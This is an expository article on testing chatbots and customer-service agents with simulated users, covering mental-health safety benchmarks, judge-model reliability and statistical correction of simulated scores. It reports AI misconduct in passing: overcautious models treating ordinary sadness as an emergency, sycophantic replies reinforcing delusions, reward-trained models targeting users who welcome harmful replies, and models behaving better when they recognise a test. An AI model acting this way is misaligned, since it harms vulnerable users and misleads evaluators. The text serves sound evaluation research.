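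The GPT-4o judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. A consensus filters out some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than a single clinician, so this figure doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time, but a judge with the same accuracy will agree with the majority 88% of the time. For a fairer comparison, Bentley and colleagues also treated the judge as one more rater, and overall agreement was almost unchanged at 0.76.

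The judge models did worse on the most serious ratings. Depending on the model, they missed 15 to 23% of the ratings where the clinicians' consensus was a high potential for harm.

Other tests also have weaker evidence for their judges than their headline agreement implies. SAFE-Teen's judge matched the clinicians' majority 91% of the time, but most of these comparisons concerned whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 concerned the quality of replies, and chance-corrected agreement on those was 0.66. In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated single exchanges, and their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with the judge's. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist, though a psychiatrist on the research team agreed more closely with the judge on whole conversations.

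The scoring rules can also make chatbots look safe in one test and unsafe in another. K-Bench averages many items, while SAFE-Teen counts a case as failed after one bad variant. Vowels and colleagues ran 125 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting through K-Bench's 200 cases, and the leading combinations scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk. In SAFE-Teen, the failure rate on indirect suicide risk was 52%. K-Bench's average includes clinical judgement, on which the mean score was 99.8, but scores for asking the questions needed to understand the risk averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93.

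### From the tested model to the product

SAFE-Teen, SIM-VAIL, VERA-MH and K-Bench access chatbots through an API, the interface that other software uses, whereas most people use an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of access with a method based on Spiral-Bench. In that benchmark, the language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may adopt conspiracy theories or show signs of mania, and GPT-5 judges the 20-turn conversations.

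Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 such conversations with each version of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and research assistants copied the messages into the chat website by hand. By the graders' scores, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. Two tests of the same API model two months apart gave opposite results. A developer therefore can't assume that an API test is too strict or too lenient for the product, or that it stays valid after an unannounced update.

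Developers also report their own tests. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. It also tested whether models could change course in real conversations that had already become concerning.

A *system card* describes a model's tests at release. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these regressions and some child-safety problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, which is the set of instructions the website gives the model. A company using the model without those instructions might not get the same protection.

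The Claude Opus 5 card reports results on user well-being and child safety comparable to Opus 4.8's, but describes some replies in harm-reduction conversations as longer and more detailed than desirable (Anthropic). The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports well-being results similar to earlier models' (Anthropic). Summaries like these are weak evidence about dependence or delusion, because good results on self-harm can hide problems with either.

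Prompts are also an unreliable substitute for testing. In K-Bench, a therapeutic prompt raised the risk score in 24 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37. The largest gain was 17.9 points, for a weak model, but the average change was 0.1.

### Training on simulated distress

Simulated conversations can supply examples of safer replies for a model to imitate. They can also serve as a reinforcement-learning environment, with rewards based on a clinical rubric. User satisfaction would be a poor reward because it can teach a model to target people who welcome harmful replies, as the therapy experiments with simulated feedback showed.

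Weilnhammer and colleagues took simulated conversations that had become concerning, replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each with a safer one, and let both versions continue. Over the next five turns, replies in the corrected version were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale. The corrections could serve as training examples, but the researchers didn't train a model on them.

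According to *PSI-Bench* (2026), several projects have used simulated patients to produce training conversations for counselling models, but have paid less attention to how the patients were designed and checked. SAFE-Teen, K-Bench, VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL measured existing models, so none of them shows whether such training helps. Anthropic's improvement from 56% to 86% doesn't isolate the effect of such training either, because the two models differed in many ways. A convincing test would be to train copies of one model with and without the simulated conversations, then use new simulators and real transcripts to compare them.

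Recognizing danger may also be the wrong skill to concentrate on. Mock and colleagues had a judge model read the written reasoning of nine chatbots. When the reasoning did not identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but included plans for only some of the required actions, 58% still failed, compared with 14% when it included plans for all of them. The cases in which the risk was identified may have been easier, but the results suggest that training should cover how a model responds to a warning sign as well as whether it recognizes one.

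A model can also learn to recognize the simulator's way of expressing distress. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study considered repetitiveness the least realistic feature of the simulated users' writing. If every simulated user in danger writes about feeling like a burden, the model may learn to respond to those words and miss Nora, who writes about a guitar. Testing with another simulator could reveal this problem, especially if its users say little about their feelings.

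Training can also make a model overcautious, as can happen when a booking agent is trained on too many difficult customers. A model trained mostly on users at risk, like VERA-MH's personas, could learn to treat every sad message as an emergency. It might give a person grieving for a pet a hotline number instead of a conversation.

To prevent this, training should include plenty of ordinary sadness and pairs like the two versions of Nora, and it should penalize both unnecessary alarms and badgering. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots whose reasoning skipped a required step almost always did so because the teenager had refused help. A reward for mentioning a crisis line every time could teach the model to repeat it to someone who has just refused to call. The model needs practice at continuing to check on such a person and finding help they might accept.

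### Caricatures, outcomes and recognizable tests

One objection is that language models play caricatures of people in distress. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication only 2.9 out of 5. Their ratings of how openly the users disclosed distress matched the instructions 36.5% of the time, when chance alone would give about a third because there were three levels. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians found the simulated teenagers mostly or very realistic, but no adolescents checked them.

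In K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues found substantial overlap in wording between simulated users and 50 people talking to a chatbot called Amanda. But the original studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only simulated users without any risk. It doesn't show whether simulated users at risk resemble real ones.

A crude simulated user can still reveal a fault. If a chatbot diagnoses a simulated teenager, it has done something it shouldn't do with any user, even if the simulation is unconvincing. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe, because a real teenager may give subtler signs.

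Real transcripts provide a partial check. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, asking each model only for the next reply. All the models showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbots. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did so, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. Giving GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation increased its delusional behaviour. The test has the same limits as any fixed-prefix replay.

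Another objection is that simulated tests don't measure whether anyone gets better or worse. *EmoAgent* (2025) gives its simulated patients psychological tests before and after a conversation, but the answers are a language model's prediction of how a patient would feel. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench measures neither help-seeking nor changes in symptoms. Some faults are clear without outcome data, such as giving no crisis contact to a person in immediate danger. But to learn how much reassurance is too much, for example, developers need studies that follow real users under clinical supervision.

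Chatbots might also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot identified the audit, but a model can react to an artificial style without mentioning it. Developers can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, though this reasoning may be incomplete. They can also compare how it replies to real and simulated messages with the same meaning.

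### What a pass establishes

Passing a test shows that one version of a model, with particular settings, met one rubric's criteria in a limited set of simulated conversations. It doesn't show that people at risk will be safer with the chatbot than without it, but it can help a developer choose between versions or decide whether a supervised trial is reasonable. Vowels and colleagues argue that the leading models' scores support careful use for low-risk emotional support, and that any clinical use needs a clear route to human help.

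Even if simulated users were perfectly realistic, a chatbot that handled 200 independent simulated cases safely could still fail in up to about 1.5% of similar cases, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Belli and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. A 1.5% failure rate would affect 18,000 of them each week.

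## Scoring an agent with simulated users and correcting the score

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent never receives the instruction that contains these details.

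The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has seven tools that change the database and eight that don't. Under the shop's written policy, which only the agent has, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei has to choose. The agent should find the order, tell her that the two options save $54.04 and $41.64, and return the bottle once she agrees. After Mei ends the conversation, a program calculates the reward:

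$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The action score is 1 if the database exactly matches the correct final version, and the output score is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts. Each is otherwise 0. An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one amount therefore scores 0 overall, the same as one that cancels the wrong order.

The tools enforce some of the policy, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the rest. An airline passenger's free baggage depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, so only the final check catches an agent that miscounts.

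In τ-bench, only the agent can use tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too. *MUA-RL* (2025), a method for training agents with simulated users, compares this to technical support. In an invented example, the agent can check whether the customer has paid the bill, but only the customer can check whether the phone is in flight mode. The agent has to explain what to do, and the customer's answer comes from a simulated phone instead of being made up by the language model.

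### Succeeding every time

An average success rate of 50% could mean that an agent always completes half the tasks, or that it completes every task half the time. To tell these apart, Yao and colleagues proposed *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

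averaged over tasks. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32. That shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because the fourth power exaggerates a rate that is too high by chance more than it shrinks one that is too low.

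Tests of programming ability often use *pass@k* instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In the same example, pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures, any four attempts include a success. This measure suits code because a developer can run several versions and keep one that works, whereas an airline can't put a customer through four conversations and keep the best booking.

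On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored about 61% for a single attempt and about 25% for succeeding in all eight attempts (pass^8). If it had a 61% chance of completing each task, its pass^8 would be only about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time and often failed others.

pass^k also magnifies the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated customer ruins 5% of conversations, an agent that never makes a mistake has a pass^8 of 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%. And because every attempt uses the same instruction and the same simulator, a high pass^k shows only that the agent copes with one customer's varying replies. It could still fail when another person brings the same problem.

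### Finding out who made the mistake

A conversation may fail because of the agent, the simulated customer or the test. A reviewer should first check that the test's recorded outcome is correct and that the instruction allows no other outcome, then compare the customer's messages with the instruction. The failure can clearly be attributed to the agent only if the test is sound and the customer either followed the instruction or made a mistake that didn't affect the result.

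Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation for simulator errors, checking whether every customer turn followed the general guidelines and the task's instruction, used the tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. They call an error *critical* if it prevents the agent from solving the task and *benign* if it doesn't. The simulated telecom customers made far fewer errors than those in the other domains, and none were critical. They attribute this to the simulated phone and tools, which tightly limit what the customer can do. These limits make the score more reliable but probably exclude some of what real customers do.

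In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared human and simulated customers on 18 τ-bench retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. They then identified by hand the causes of 45 failures with each kind of customer.

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

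If an agent fails in 30% of simulated conversations and these proportions apply, the simulated customer alone causes 12 of those 30 points. The developer can't just add 12 points to the score, because the agent might have failed some of these tasks anyway. Rerunning only the failures would also inflate the score, since it gives the agent a second chance when the customer's mistake hurt it but not when a mistake helped it. Zheng and colleagues found that simulated customers broke their own rules in at least a third of successful conversations. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of all conversations, and the developer should rerun every faulty one, whether the agent succeeded or failed.

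Human participants caused a larger share of the failures in their conversations than simulated customers did in theirs. Seshadri and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance, which an agent will also face in real use. But the participants were working from written instructions, and could overlook a line about paying by gift card, a mistake that a customer with their own gift card might not make. The success rate with participants may therefore be lower than with real customers.

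The database check adds its own errors. In the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants rated 33% of the conversations that passed the check as failures or only partial successes. The check also can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. When participants reported that the shop's or airline's policy ruled out their request and that the agent explained this clearly, the conversation passed 81% of the time.

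### The same tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulator matters by running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. The GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Variation between runs would not easily explain this nine-point range. Newer models may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, which could account for some of the difference.

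To compare the simulation with people, the researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. They chose the set by difficulty, after running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The agent had completed three of the chosen tasks in none of the five runs, three in one run, and so on up to five. Its success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% on this set, compared with 45.2% with the American participants.

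This small difference hides large errors in both directions. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent would have done better on some of these tasks in new runs with the same simulator. Selection doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39% as easily, because the average success rate on retail tasks was above 60% and new runs would tend to move up towards that average. But each difficulty level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

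The difficulty labels were also unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. Some would probably have changed in any rerun.

The simulated score was also much more accurate for some Americans than for others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with White participants who mostly used Standard American English, and on 39.4% with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English. A simulated rate of 50% is within one point of the first group's result but more than ten points too high for the second.

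The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% compared with 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 members. Because dialect and race coincide in this sample, the study can't show that wording alone caused the difference. Wording may have contributed, since the agent more often chose the right action with the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English, in 39% of their tasks compared with 25%.

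Differences between countries were smaller. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.5% with Kenyans and 43.7% with Nigerians. None of the differences between countries was statistically significant.

Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai raised the simulated success rate to 55.6%, further from the Indian participants' 46.2%. Yet the calibration error, which compares success rates at each level of difficulty, fell by 7.9 points. Seshadri and colleagues had sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels after changing the prompt, so a lower calibration error didn't mean the overall score was more accurate.

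### Why studies disagree about the direction of the error

Phan and colleagues report a larger gap for a GPT-5.5 agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4 to 84.4% of the time with three frontier models as the customer.

The human and simulated success rates may come from different agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found a 63.6% success rate with people, but their agent was GPT-5.2. The other human reference values that Phan and colleagues use match that study too. If they also took the success rate from it, part of the roughly 20-point gap may reflect a difference between the two agents. The earlier study tested the same agent with people and simulators, and its highest rate with a simulated customer was 77.8%, about 14 points above the rate with people.

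Other simulators, such as the two small Qwen models in Phan and colleagues' comparison, make agents look worse than they do with people. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, agents also had lower success rates with all four models specialized in imitating people than with actual people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. A simulator can make tasks easier by volunteering details or harder by forgetting requirements, and the direction of the total error depends on which it does more often.

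Whether a simulator underestimates or overestimates an agent's success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. On the harder of the two difficulty levels from *Lost in Simulation*, the success rate was 0% with simulated users and 30.8% with people. On the easier level, it was 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with people. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of task would give 30% in simulation and 35% with people, so the simulator would underestimate the agent's success rate. If 80% of the tasks came from the easier level, the rates would be 48% and 37%, and the same simulator would overestimate it.

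The sign of a simulator's error can also depend on which people it is compared with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed participants who played their role badly, which probably raised the human success rate. A simulator's score may also be five points too low for one group of customers and five points too high for another.

### When a ranking survives

If a simulator's errors are the same for two agents, the simulator still ranks them correctly. It reverses their order only if its errors favor the worse agent by more than the difference between the agents' real scores.

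Errors are most likely to cancel between two versions of an agent that talk to customers in the same way, for example when one has a faster flight search. They are less likely to cancel when the agents differ in how they handle something the simulator gets wrong. Suppose agent A assumes that the customer's first message is complete, while agent B checks. With real customers, who leave things out, A completes 60% of bookings and B 66%. With simulated customers, who state everything at once, A completes 82% and B 79%. The developer would choose the wrong agent, although both scores are too high. (These figures are invented.)

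*Lost in Simulation* and Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study each tested only one agent with people, so neither can show how often simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do. Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested 24 flight-booking agents and found that the simulated customer's scores agreed with people's much less closely among the better agents than overall. A simulator may therefore be good enough to reject bad agents but of little help in choosing between good ones.

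Phan and colleagues tested three versions of an agent with nine simulated users, none of which the agent had trained with, and got the same ranking each time. One version had trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, one with MIMESIS, and one with MIMESIS and an additional coaching method. The coached version's lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one simulator's quirks, but all nine could share a flaw. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

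### Correcting the score with people

The same small set can also correct the score. The developer runs the simulator on many tasks, then gives another random sample of tasks to both people and the simulator. The average difference on these paired tasks estimates the simulator's error. With *S* for the result of a simulated conversation and *H* for the result with a person, each 1 or 0, the corrected score is

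$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - S_j)$$

This works like the doubly robust estimate for logged conversations, in which a few real outcomes correct a model's predictions.

In a hypothetical example, the airline's agent succeeds in 83% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 other tasks, it succeeds 64% of the time with people and 84% with the simulator. The correction is 64 − 84 = −20 points, so the corrected score is 63%. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the same kind of task, the corrected score is an unbiased estimate of the agent's success rate with people, even if the simulator is unrealistic.

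Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the estimate precise. Its standard error comes from both samples:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(S)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(H - S)}{n}}$$

The variance of the differences depends on how often people and the simulator disagree about a task. The same rates of 64% and 84% can arise in different ways:

| Result on the 100 paired tasks | Frequent disagreement | Less disagreement |
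| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with both | 58 | 64 |
| Success only with the simulator | 26 | 20 |
| Success only with people | 6 | 0 |
| Failure with both | 10 | 16 |
| Standard error of corrected score | 5.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Standard error using people alone | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |

In the middle column, people and the simulator disagree on 32 of the 100 tasks. The variance of the differences is 0.32 − 0.20² = 0.28, which contributes 0.28/100 = 0.0028 to the squared standard error. The 1,000 simulated tasks add 0.83 × 0.17/1,000, or about 0.00014. The standard error is the square root of the total, or 0.054.

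The developer would have done better to ignore the simulator and report the 64% from people, which has a standard error of only 4.8 points. In the right-hand column, the simulator is just as far off on average, but it succeeds on every task where people do. Here the correction reduces the standard error to 4.2 points, as much as testing about 32 more people would.

A simulator is therefore useful here if it tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks as people, even if its average is far too high. An accurate average isn't enough. If a simulator also succeeded 64% of the time but its successes were unrelated to people's, the standard error would be 7.0 points.

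Even an unlimited number of simulated tasks would reduce the standard error in the middle column only from 5.4 to 5.3 points. Running the simulator several times on each paired task and averaging the results can reduce it more, because some disagreements arise by chance in a single run.

The developer can also reduce the simulator's influence by multiplying every *S* in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 uses only the human results, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The best weight is about 0.29 in the middle column and 0.69 in the right-hand one, which gives standard errors of 4.7 and 4.0 points. Weighting keeps a poor simulator from adding much error, but it doesn't make the simulator more informative. Estimating the weight from the same 100 tasks adds a little error, so the actual standard errors would be slightly larger.

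### What the correction doesn't cover

A correction applies to one agent, one simulator and one group of people. Reusing last month's −20 points for a new agent assumes that the simulator overrates both agents equally, which a comparison has to establish. In *Lost in Simulation*, the correction would have been about +1 point for speakers of Standard American English and −11 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single correction from a mixed sample would hide this difference.

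If the paired sample contains a larger share of hard tasks than the full set, the developer should calculate a separate correction for each difficulty level and weight each correction by that level's share of the full set. The difficulty labels should come from earlier runs, not from the runs used for the correction, to avoid the selection problem in *Lost in Simulation*.

The correction also doesn't remove errors in the scoring program, because the same program scores the agent with both people and simulators. The corrected score estimates how often the agent would pass the database check with people, not how often customers would be satisfied.

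pass^k is harder to correct, because the developer needs a different person for each attempt at a task. The human result then includes differences between people, while the simulated one includes only variation in a single simulated customer's replies.

Even a good correction leaves too much uncertainty to tell similar agents apart. If two agents are tested on separate samples, each with a standard error of 4.2 points, their corrected scores must differ by about 12 points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Having people test both agents on the same tasks can reduce the difference needed, as long as each person gets a task only once.

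### What a report should state

Anyone reporting a simulated score should give the versions of the agent, the simulator and the task set, along with the simulator's prompt and temperature. They should also give the number of tasks and attempts, the success rate with at least one other simulator, and the share of audited conversations in which the simulated customer or the test was at fault. They should state whether the developer removed or reran those conversations.

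If people took part, the developer should report who they were, how it recruited them, whether they were role-playing, and which conversations it excluded. It should present the human, simulated and corrected rates side by side, with a standard error for each, and break the results down by user group and difficulty.

For the airline's agent, the score could read: "83% on 1,000 simulated tasks; 64% with people and 84% with the simulator on 100 paired tasks; corrected score 63%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 74%." The report should also include the number of tasks that succeeded only with the simulator (26) and only with people (6). A reader can work out from those counts that the human sample alone would have given a more precise answer.
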